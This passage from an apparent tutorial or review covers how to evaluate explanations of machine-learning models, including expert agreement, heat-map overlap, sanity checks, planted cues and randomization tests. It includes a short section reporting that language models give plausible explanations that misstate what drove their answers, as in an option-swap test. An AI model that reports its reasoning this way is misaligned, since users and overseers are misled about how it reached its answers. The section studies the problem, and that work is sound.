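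The last form of comparison uses an established mechanism instead of an expert's opinion. For instance, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) cites researchers who derived target explanations from the physics of the stress field around the tip of a crack in a material. A mechanism is less subjective than an opinion, but it describes the crack, and a network that detects cracks could be using something else in the image.

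### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Suppose a loan officer ranks the four features by how much they should matter: missed payments, debt, income, postcode. Explanation B, which never queries the model, gives the same order, so its rank correlation with the officer's ranking is 1. Explanation A, which is correct, puts postcode first and income last, and its rank correlation is −0.4.

To conclude from a match that an explanation is faithful, one has to assume several things:

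1. The expert knows which features really matter for the outcome.
2. The model has learned to use the same features in the same order.
3. A faithful explanation of the model would therefore match the expert.
4. An unfaithful explanation would probably not match.

The second assumption is the weak point, because people usually want an explanation in order to find out whether the model works the way an expert does. The assumption is false for the loan model, which gives the postcode the largest weight. No faithful ranking can therefore match the officer's, so B's perfect score proves that B has the wrong order.

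The fourth assumption also fails for B. B matches the loan officer's order because its author and the officer both started from the bank's usual reasons. Luck is not the explanation, since a random order of four features would match only once in 24 tries. In medical images, the common source can be the image itself. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that a heat map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the network's built-in tendencies, even if the model used other evidence. If a tumour is brighter than the tissue around it, a method that mostly picks up contrast will highlight the tumour whatever evidence the model used.

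A mismatch is ambiguous in a different way. When the officer sees explanation A and its −0.4, there are at least three possible errors. The model may be wrong to use the postcode, perhaps because the postcode stands in for ethnic background. The explanation may be wrong about the model. Or the officer may be wrong about borrowers. If a large employer has closed, people in some postcodes may really default more often without the officer having noticed.

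These possibilities need different fixes, and the officer's reaction alone isn't enough to tell which one applies. The lender can test the explanation by setting the postcode to 0 and running the model again, and can test the officer's belief by comparing repayment records for applicants who differ only in postcode. If the postcode does predict default, the lender still has to decide whether using it is legal and fair, which no explanation method can determine.

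An expert and an explanation can disagree without either being wrong. In the blood-pressure example from Haufe and colleagues, a doctor might object to "age" based on what they know about the disease, when the explanation only describes the model.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Medical imaging has the most numerical evidence on this kind of check, because radiologists and pathologists outline lesions anyway. Three measures are common. If X is the area that the heat map highlights and E is the area that the expert outlined, then:

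- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that X and E share, divided by the area that either covers.
- The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area, divided by the area of X plus the area of E.
- The hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point of the map falls inside E.

If an expert outlines 20 squares of a 100-square image and the map highlights 30, with 15 squares in both, IoU is 15/35, or about 0.43, and Dice is 30/50, or 0.60. For a single image, Dice always equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so both measures rank any two maps the same way, and a paper that reports the same ranking on both has no additional evidence for its result.

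Overlap also depends on the size of the lesion. A map that highlights the entire image gets an IoU of 0.20 here, but it would get 0.60 if the lesion filled 60 squares. An IoU therefore means little unless it is compared with that of an uninformative map on the same images.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heat-map methods on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same images, which showed how closely the two groups agreed. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map, performed best overall. Its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the second group's on average, and 76% lower for lung lesions.

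The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how hard a mismatch is to interpret. The model detected these devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in only about 36% of cases. The network may have recognized the devices from something nearby, or Grad-CAM's map may be too coarse to pick out a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the model or the heat-map method causes the poor localization.

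The experts' outlines were also less reliable than they look. On two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the second group of radiologists did, by 56% in the case of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The two groups of radiologists probably drew the boundaries of consolidation differently, since a coarse heat map is unlikely to locate it better than radiologists do. The results also depend on the measure used, as one heat map had an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

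An expert can also score heat maps by eye. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist made a blinded assessment of 150 heat maps from an older type of network. Only 37 highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. This failure could again come from either the network or the heat-map method.

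A high agreement score is also hard to interpret. *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.85 between heat maps and the radiologists' consensus, slightly above the 0.82 between radiologists, and treats it as a measure of "explainability performance". But a program could score 1 by copying the consensus, so a high kappa doesn't show that the heat maps explain the model.

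The explanation method that agrees best with experts may not be the one most faithful to the model. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) measured both agreement and faithfulness on images of lymph-node tissue. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' outlines, with a mean IoU of 0.52 on the best network. SHAP came third of five, at 0.46, but had the highest faithfulness score, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the most important pixels are replaced.

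da Silva also reports that better classifiers had better overlap, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of network and method. Those 15 combinations involve only three networks, so the result could easily change with a fourth.

Poolpol and colleagues found a similar split in breast MRI. In a malignant case they show, every method that explained the predicted class highlighted the lesion. They then blocked parts of the image in the order each method ranked them and tracked the model's confidence. The average score ran from 0.336 for the best two methods to 0.447 for the worst, where lower is better and a random order scored 0.512. Maps that all seem to highlight the tumour can therefore differ considerably in how faithfully they reflect the model. The model was only 57% accurate on three classes, so the ranking might change for a stronger one. The main point still holds because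 an explanation should be faithful even to a weak model.

Most of these figures leave out the cases where an explanation would be most useful. Saporta and colleagues computed their main results only on X-rays where the model had correctly found the condition, and da Silva did the same with tissue images. They left out false alarms because healthy tissue has no expert tumour outline to compare with the heat map. A doctor can therefore learn little from good average overlap about the heat map for a false alarm.

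Researchers can also raise agreement deliberately. Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers with an extra penalty for explanations that strayed from the object's outline. The pictures showed items of clothing on unrelated backgrounds, with planted shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner. The penalty raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points. But when the researchers made the shortcut useless, the penalty improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on pictures with the background removed improved it by up to 4.8 points. The penalty therefore improved how the explanations looked more than it reduced the models' reliance on the shortcuts.

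### What experts do with an explanation

Experts could in principle give little weight to an explanation until someone has shown that it describes the model. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether they do this in a study of 22 doctors and 22 computer science students.

Each participant classified images and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction for each one, consisting of a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The region was in either the right or the wrong place, according to subject knowledge. The score, which the researchers explained beforehand, was either very high or very low (for example, 0.95 or 0.05). The participant then recommended or rejected the model on a five-point scale from 2 to −2. The researchers had invented the models and drawn the highlights by hand, and they told participants that each model was 97% accurate.

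The design separates knowledge from profession. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays, but the researchers taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The table gives the average change in the recommendation.

| Change in the explanation | X-rays: doctors (experts) | X-rays: students | Butterflies: students (taught) | Butterflies: doctors (untaught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
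| Wrong to right region, high faithfulness | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Wrong to right region, low faithfulness | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Low to high faithfulness, right region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Low to high faithfulness, wrong region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The 1.81-point shift in the first row is sensible, because a doctor should reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of the lung. The 1.11-point shift in the row below is worrying. A very low faithfulness score means that the highlighted region reveals almost nothing about the model, so its position should not have affected the doctors' responses. One doctor wrote that a heat map in the right place was "more important than any F value stats", referring to the faithfulness score.

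The students who had just learned about butterflies behaved like the doctors with X-rays, so a few minutes of teaching was enough to produce the effect. The doctors judging butterflies hardly reacted to the position of the highlight. Subject knowledge seems to draw people towards plausible explanations, whether or not they have a medical degree.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the four relevant differences, the 0.80 for doctors judging butterflies, was statistically significant after correction for 36 tests (the threshold was 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001). The students' reactions to X-rays were all small. It is also unclear whether the doctors ignored faithfulness, because their difference of 0.82 (p = 0.0026) narrowly missed the threshold in a small sample.

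The 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed were more divided about plausible explanations. They generally preferred feature-importance charts because they could read them at a glance, but one found such charts almost "not believable" for complex decisions. The researchers warn that simple explanations may strengthen confirmation bias when they match the user's expectations, and that experienced users may dismiss simple explanations altogether.

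Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) studied expert comparison in a clinic in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* Over 18 months, they followed a team in Norway whose model predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The fieldwork included 73 hours of observation with clinicians, who saw the model's predictions for nine infants.

The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations. For the second infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and a specialist asked to see what the model had based this on. The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. When the model gave the third infant a risk of 8%, the clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that this could be a sign of cerebral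 palsy but was usually a coincidence when there were no other signs.

The graph shows the model's own output for each stretch of video, so it can't misrepresent the model in the way a heat map can. But the clinicians themselves proposed the clenched fist as the explanation, and the model could have reacted to a blanket or a change of light in the same five seconds. Finding a medically sensible reason in a flagged clip shows only that such a reason can be found, even though it feels like confirmation that the model used it.

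For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did an additional movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs but decided to watch the child more closely.

The clinicians handled the mismatch well by treating it as a reason to look again rather than assuming that either side was right. But this doesn't show that the model was right, because clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only between the ages of one and two. The agreement on most of the other infants is also weak evidence. Nine in ten children in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a program that always printed a low number would have agreed with the clinicians most of the time.

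### Convincing reasons from language models

Language models make the problem worse because they are good at producing reasons that experts accept. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, trace this to training. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, and developers then tune them towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters can see whether an explanation is coherent, but not whether it describes the model's computation. Training therefore rewards plausibility directly, and an unfaithful explanation will often match what an expert expects.

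Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the number of days since the patient's last visit and the weekday of the appointment. The explanation instead lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which a doctor finds medically reasonable, so the doctor accepts the prediction. Comparing the explanation with medical knowledge would not reveal that it is wrong about the model, and might well make the doctor more confident.

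They also describe an actual test that another group devised in 2023. A model had to classify the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as implausible (option A) or plausible (option B). It chose B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, the model chose B again, which now meant implausible, with the explanation that midfielders don't typically take throw-ins. The position of the options seems to have driven both answers, but neither explanation mentioned it. A football expert who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to object to it.

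Swapping the options exposes the problem because it changes the input and does not rely on the expert's opinion. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations for chest X-ray classifiers, also tests explanations by changing the input. A second model finds the part of the X-ray that the text refers to, and the researchers cover that part and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. They score plausibility separately and do not judge faithfulness against the radiologists' evidence.

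Sometimes the language model only puts another method's numbers into words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) breaks this kind of text into single claims to verify each one. This is more demanding than asking a neurologist whether the text sounds right, and it can catch a true medical statement that has no basis in the numbers, though not a mistake in the numbers themselves.

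### When expert judgement is the right test

Expert comparison works much better once the explanation has been shown by other means to be faithful to the model. A mismatch then points to an error by the model or the expert, rather than a flaw in the explanation.

The best-known case is the husky-and-wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Before showing anyone an explanation, the researchers ran their deliberately bad classifier on 60 further photographs. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. This test let them confirm that the snow LIME highlighted was something the classifier really used, rather than a quirk of LIME. The students who saw the explanations knew that snow doesn't turn a husky into a wolf, and most of them rightly concluded that the classifier was flawed.

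Another experiment in the same paper shows that even amateur knowledge can improve a model. Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers. They recruited people online with no training in machine learning and showed each person explanations of ten predictions, with ten words per explanation. The participants struck out words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. The researchers repeated the process twice with new participants. Participants spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round.

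The retrained classifiers did better on the web pages from outside the newsgroups, which the participants had never seen. This is stronger evidence than approval from experts, because the outside pages were an independent test. If the explanations had listed words that the classifier didn't use, deleting them would have changed little. The participants' choices were also fairly consistent. They removed about 200 words on average, of which 174 were chosen by at least half of the participants.

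A plausible explanation is enough for some purposes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorized the answer, but explaining how it retrieved 120 from memory would not help the student. The student needs to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and a maths teacher is the right person to judge that explanation. It becomes a problem only if someone presents it as an account of how the model works.

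### How to run a better comparison

The simplest improvement is to have experts write down their expectations before they see any explanation. People easily make sense of a list once they have seen it, as the clinicians did with the clenched fist. In the Norwegian study, the hospital allowed the team to show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment. That rule protected the infants and also kept the model from influencing the judgement it was compared with. For the loan, the officer should write two rankings, one of what ought to matter and one of what the model probably uses. If the two differed greatly, it would mean that even the officer does not expect a faithful explanation to look sensible.

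For images, the rules for drawing outlines should also be set first. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* describes a plan to have experts outline plant disease symptoms in 60 images per disease, each from a different plant, using marking criteria for each disease and a definition of early-stage symptoms. The experts' outlines were not ready in time, so the researchers withdrew their earlier claim that the highlighted regions correspond to lesions. They kept only the claim they had tested, that the regions affect the model's confidence.

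The sample should include some of the model's incorrect predictions. If the model reports a tumour that isn't there, experts have nothing to outline, but they can suggest what might have misled the model. Someone can then test the suggestion by covering that part of the image.

The experts should not know which method produced which explanation, or which method the team hopes will do best. Ideally, they should come from outside the team's own department. Several experts should work separately, and the team should report how far they agreed, because professionals can disagree substantially. Da Silva cites studies in which experienced pathologists disagreed on more than 20% of identical slides.

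Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, although their experts rated chatbot answers to mental-health questions, not explanations of models. Three psychiatrists scored 360 answers using the same instructions. Their intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same answers the same scores, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on which quality of the answers they were rating. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. Averaging such scores may produce a number that reflects nobody's view. If experts on explanations disagree like this, researchers should report each expert's verdict and find out why the verdicts differ.

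Finally, the experts should score random controls mixed in with the real explanations. For the loan, a control could list the four features in random order. Of the 24 possible orders, one matches the officer's exactly and three more differ only by a swap of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A random list therefore reaches 0.8 or better one time in six, so testing a single applicant isn't enough to show whether an explanation is good or matched the officer's order by chance.

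For medical images, Poolpol and colleagues used a random ranking of image patches as a control for their faithfulness test, and such a ranking can also serve as a control for overlap. A heat map from another patient is a tougher control because it reproduces the places where lesions usually occur. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later husky-and-wolf study in which one group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model. This control guards against the possibility that people try harder when given any map. The real methods did better than the control, which makes the original result more convincing.

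None of these precautions would help explanation A, because every step measures agreement with loan officers. Several blinded loan officers with written expectations would still prefer B, and B would easily beat the random lists.

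## Sanity checks with known answers

Loan officers can't detect the errors in Explanation B because those errors are about the model, and loan officers' knowledge is about borrowers. Someone who already knows part of the right answer about the model is more likely to notice them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 people ticked "sanity checks relevant to the problem domain", which seems to describe this kind of check.

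Researchers who write about sanity checks for explanations, however, usually mean the randomization tests that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which evaluators scramble the model's weights or training labels and check whether the explanation changes. These tests require no domain knowledge. The survey's wording fits domain sanity checks better, but respondents could have read it either way. The published results don't include details of what the 13 people did, so the 38% figure is not evidence that people run randomization tests.

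### Six quick checks

The simplest domain check is to change an input that should have no effect on the output. In the loan example, a developer sets the applicant's income to 0, then to 5, and runs the model each time. The score stays at 6, so income contributed nothing to it. Explanation A assigns income a contribution of 0 and Explanation B assigns it 1, so B is wrong about this model, whether or not income ought to matter.

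The developer should repeat the check with different values of the other features. Suppose a model flags anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the flag in place, although together they are the whole reason for it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection to tests that remove features one after another. A failure also doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature with values that are typical given the others, so they can credit an input that the model doesn't use if it correlates with one that it does.

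Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a bug in Captum, a popular software library, by testing explanation methods on irrelevant inputs. They built a network by hand in which some inputs add the same amount to every class's score. These inputs cannot matter, because the network's last step turns the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, had an average error of 62.9 on this test, while the other methods had an error of 0. Captum was applying a correction at the wrong step, and DeepLIFT's error fell to 0 once the researchers applied it at the right one. On networks trained in the usual way, DeepLIFT's error was only 0.002, so testing those networks alone would have missed the bug.

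A direction check uses an effect whose sign the developer knows. One more unit of debt raises the loan score by 2, so debt should count against this applicant. Both explanations pass, since both give debt +2. But the right sign also depends on the baseline input. If the lender compares an applicant whose debt is 1 with a typical borrower whose debt is 3, debt contributes 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The minus sign is correct because this applicant has less debt than the typical borrower. Some explanations have no sign to check, such as the absolute value of the gradient, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use.

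If the developer knows the direction only from experience with borrowers, a mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation. A lender that gives large loans only to its safest customers could end up with a model that predicts lower risk for borrowers with more debt. Increasing the debt in the model's input would show whether its predicted risk falls.

For a noise check, the developer adds a column of random numbers to the training data, retrains the model and looks at how much credit the explanation gives the column. The credit should be close to zero, but a flexible model can memorize chance patterns in its training data and use the noise, in which case an explanation that credits the column is faithful. The developer can test for this by shuffling the column and rerunning the model, because the predictions will change only if the model uses the column. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) builds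 the idea into a benchmark. In one of its artificial data sets, only five of 20 columns determine the right answer, and a score called "noise mass" penalizes credit given to uninformative columns. Explanation B would pass a noise check because the new column isn't on its fixed list of reasons.

Duplicating a feature is harder to interpret. If the developer copies the debt column and retrains, the new model could give each copy a weight of 1, or give one copy 2 and the other 0. The predictions are identical either way, and the two copies together should still contribute 2 for our applicant. If they don't, either the explanation is wrong or retraining changed the model, and resetting both copies at once shows which. Even a correct explanation can mislead. If the weight is split evenly, each copy of debt ties with missed payments, and someone reading the ranking would underrate debt. Real data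 often contain near-duplicates, such as total debt and monthly repayments, that cause the same problem.

A leaked variable reveals the outcome a model is supposed to predict, like a debt-collection code that the lender records only after a default. To test for this, the developer trains the model with and without the suspected variable. If accuracy drops sharply without it, the original model was relying on it, and explanations of that model should rank it among the most important variables. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case in which a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most cancer cases come from the centre, so a model can learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer.

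The last check is to repeat the explanation with another random seed, keeping the model and the applicant fixed. LIME's results will vary a little because it samples randomly, so the developer should decide beforehand how much variation is too much. For a refusal letter with two reasons, a sensible limit is that the two reasons never change. Large variation often means the method took too few samples, which is easy to fix. Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test because it produces a different model, whose correct explanation may differ too.

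### Planting the answer

In these checks, the evaluator usually knows only part of the right answer. An evaluator can know more of it by planting a cue in the training data and confirming that the trained model relies on that cue. The evaluator then checks whether the explanation identifies the cue.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that the network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and forests without animals, and it still gave the matching label 97% of the time. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer, using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look (1 means identical).

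The strict answer gives all the credit to the background. The relaxed answer weights the strict one by the attribution for the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed answer, and the researchers concluded that the methods can detect this kind of cue. But the relaxed answer is easier to match because it is partly the method's own output. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored highest against the relaxed answer, at 0.98, but only 0.075 against the strict one. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the strict answer.

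The strict answer may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. The 97% shows that the background was enough for the network to give an answer, but the network may also have used the animal, so a map that highlights the dog could be faithful.

Zhou and colleagues got around this by making the animals useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned each photograph a positive or negative label by the equivalent of a coin toss, and altered only the positive ones, for example with a watermark or a blur. The species no longer predicts the label, so a model that ignores the alteration can expect only 50% accuracy. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95%, and for those almost all the attribution should fall in the region that the alteration affects:

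share in the region = (sum of |attribution| inside the region) / (sum of |attribution| over the whole image)

The region counts even in unaltered images, because a model can use a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label. SHAP had the highest average share of the five methods, at 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a second model that does not rely on the cue, as a control. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class paired with the cue in training.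 They counted a model as relying on the cue if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time. The control models' predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The table shows how similar each method's maps were to a map that highlights only the tag. All the images contained the tag. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

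| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, ignores tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

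A map that highlights only the tag is wrong for a model that ignores the tag, so the scores in those rows should be much lower. They are somewhat lower for hand X-rays, but for dogs they differ little, and plain gradients score higher for the model that ignores the tag. A highlighted tag in a dog photograph is therefore little evidence of which model is being explained. Without the control, the scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs would have looked like a success.

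A control can also provide evidence for a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlight the espresso for the trained network, but highlight both photographs for networks that had not learned the task. The demonstration was small and judged by eye, and the trained network was only about 77% accurate.

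All these tests assume that someone knows which cue to look for. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. If the engineer inspects only images without the tag, even a perfect explanation cannot highlight it. On such images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the tag-reliant model and the control, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But the engineer has only the faulty model, so he or she cannot make this comparison. The researchers found the blurred background hard to detect even when they knew about it.

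People did little better in an experiment with 200 participants. Those who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty model a median recommendation of 3 out of 5 with each type of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been warned, only one group rejected the model, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measures how much the model's predictions depend on a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect a particular concept.

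Tests with planted words in text classifiers have also produced mixed results. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that some of the most popular configurations of explanation methods did poorly even on simple cues, while a method others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model.

### Benchmarks with built-in answers

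Synthetic benchmarks go further by controlling the whole input, so that researchers can measure how much each part matters. For *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure how much the beak matters, they generate the same bird without one and run the model again:

importance of the beak = f(bird) − f(bird without beak)

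Erasing the beak from an ordinary photograph would leave a strange patch. Here, the model was trained on pictures of birds with missing parts, including some without beaks.

A part counts as irrelevant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%, and the test penalizes an explanation for including it. Another test compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with their measured importance. Across 24 combinations of model and explanation method, the methods tended to find the important areas, but all of them were weak at showing how much each part mattered. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another. Hesse and colleagues allow that one number per part may be too crude a description of the model. Their measurement also treats each part separately, so it could miss the effect of two parts that substitute for each other.

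Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned these birds into black-and-white silhouettes and found a similar pattern. LIME scored 0.93 at telling relevant areas from irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is chance. But it scored 0.29 on a measure of how well it divided the credit, where 1 is perfect, and no method exceeded 0.38.

Their results for tabular data favor one method more clearly, partly because of how they define the right answer. Plain gradients scored 0.98 on dividing the credit, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, 0.60 for a version of SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. The benchmark measures a feature's importance by lowering the feature's value one step on a 100-step scale. This is almost the definition of a gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP explain the difference from a baseline input.

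The loan formula shows how much this can matter. Take the earlier applicant whose debt is 4 and whose postcode value is 1, and let missed payments also be 1. Lowering each feature by one small step changes the score in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the benchmark's answer would be (0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0). The contributions relative to a baseline of zeros are 3, 8 and 1, or (0.25, 0.67, 0.08, 0) as shares. The benchmark's measure adds up the smaller of the two shares for each feature:

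0.25 + 0.33 + 0.08 + 0 ≈ 0.67

Integrated Gradients would score only 0.67 despite getting the contributions exactly right, so its low score in the benchmark is weak evidence against it.

Lee and colleagues use hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. Nearly every method had zero error on a plain weighted sum like the loan formula. Errors were larger when one feature cancelled another, as when a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken fever medicine. They ranged from 0.055 for a method that estimates SHAP values by sampling many orders of the features to 0.470 for KernelSHAP, which estimates them by fitting a weighted sum. Both methods estimate the same kind of average, so much of the gap probably comes from the approximation. Repeating KernelSHAP with another seed might have revealed this.

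### From planted cues to real ones

The planted answer is only correct if the model uses the cue as intended. Lee and colleagues also trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and one version responds to the word more reliably than the other. The most direct method, which removes each word in turn and measures the effect, assigned the trigger word all the credit in the more reliable model but only 8% in the other. The less reliable model may often have been responding to something else, so the other methods' low scores on it are weak evidence against those methods.

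Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier benchmark from Yang (2019). *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* reports that some methods give too much credit to unimportant features. The benchmark assumes that a model trained to recognize scenes will also use an object that tends to appear in them, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the model could rely on the scene alone.

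Planted cues also tend to be simpler than natural ones. A hospital tag sits in one place, and in many experiments it predicts the label perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) mention a real hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image and so leaves no particular region for a heat map to highlight. Finding a tag is therefore weak evidence that a method would have caught the scanner problem. A miss is more informative, because a method that overlooks an obvious cue is unlikely to do better with a subtle one. Adding a cue may also be an easier test than removing one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that, for features inside a language model, attribution located inserted sentiment well above chance but deleted sentiment hardly at all.

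Researchers can make the test more realistic by varying the cue's strength. The clothing pictures in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* contained a coloured patch, a background or a tint that matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, where chance was 10%. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained separate classifiers with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. As the block becomes more common, the classifier relies less on the real content of the images, so an explanation should give that content less credit. A method that always highlights coloured blocks could pass a test with a single cue, but it would have trouble tracking these changes.

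Even a well-designed check is easy to pass if someone chooses it after seeing the explanation. Suppose the developer looks at Explanation B and decides to test debt, the feature they understand best. Resetting debt to 0 lowers the score by 2, as B predicts, so B passes. But B is wrong about the other three features, and testing any two features would have shown this. The developer should choose the features and the pass mark before looking at the explanation, or test all four, which takes four more runs of the model.

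## Randomization tests

Unlike a domain check, a randomization test doesn't require anyone to know part of the right answer beforehand. The tester uses randomization to destroy what the model has learned, explains the same input again, and compares the new explanation with the old one. If the explanation stays the same even though the model has changed completely, it can't have been describing what the model had learned.

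*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) proposed two ways of doing this. Weight randomization replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers. Label randomization trains a second network on the same examples with the labels shuffled, so that the inputs no longer predict the labels.

### Scrambling the loan score

Suppose the developer replaces the weights in the loan formula with random numbers and gets

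f = −1·postcode + 0.5·debt + 3·missed payments + 2·income

For the applicant whose features all equal 1, Explanation A changes from (3, 2, 1, 0) to (−1, 0.5, 3, 2). The table ranks the features by the absolute value of their contributions.

| Feature | A before | A after | Rank before | Rank after | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Debt | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
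| Income | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 16)/60 = −0.6. Explanation A has changed a great deal, so it passes. Explanation B ignores the model, so it is still (0, 2, 3, 1). Its rank correlation is 1, and it fails. If B's numbers were rescaled to add up to the new score of 4.5, it would pass the completeness check but still fail this test, because their order would stay the same.

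Two bad explanations would still pass. One is a routine that prints four random numbers, since its output changes on every run, whether or not the model has changed. The other reads the weights correctly but assigns them to the features in reverse order, so it is wrong both before and after randomization. Its output changes from (0, 1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 0.5, −1), and the rank correlation is −0.6, the same as for A, because it depends on the model as much as A does.

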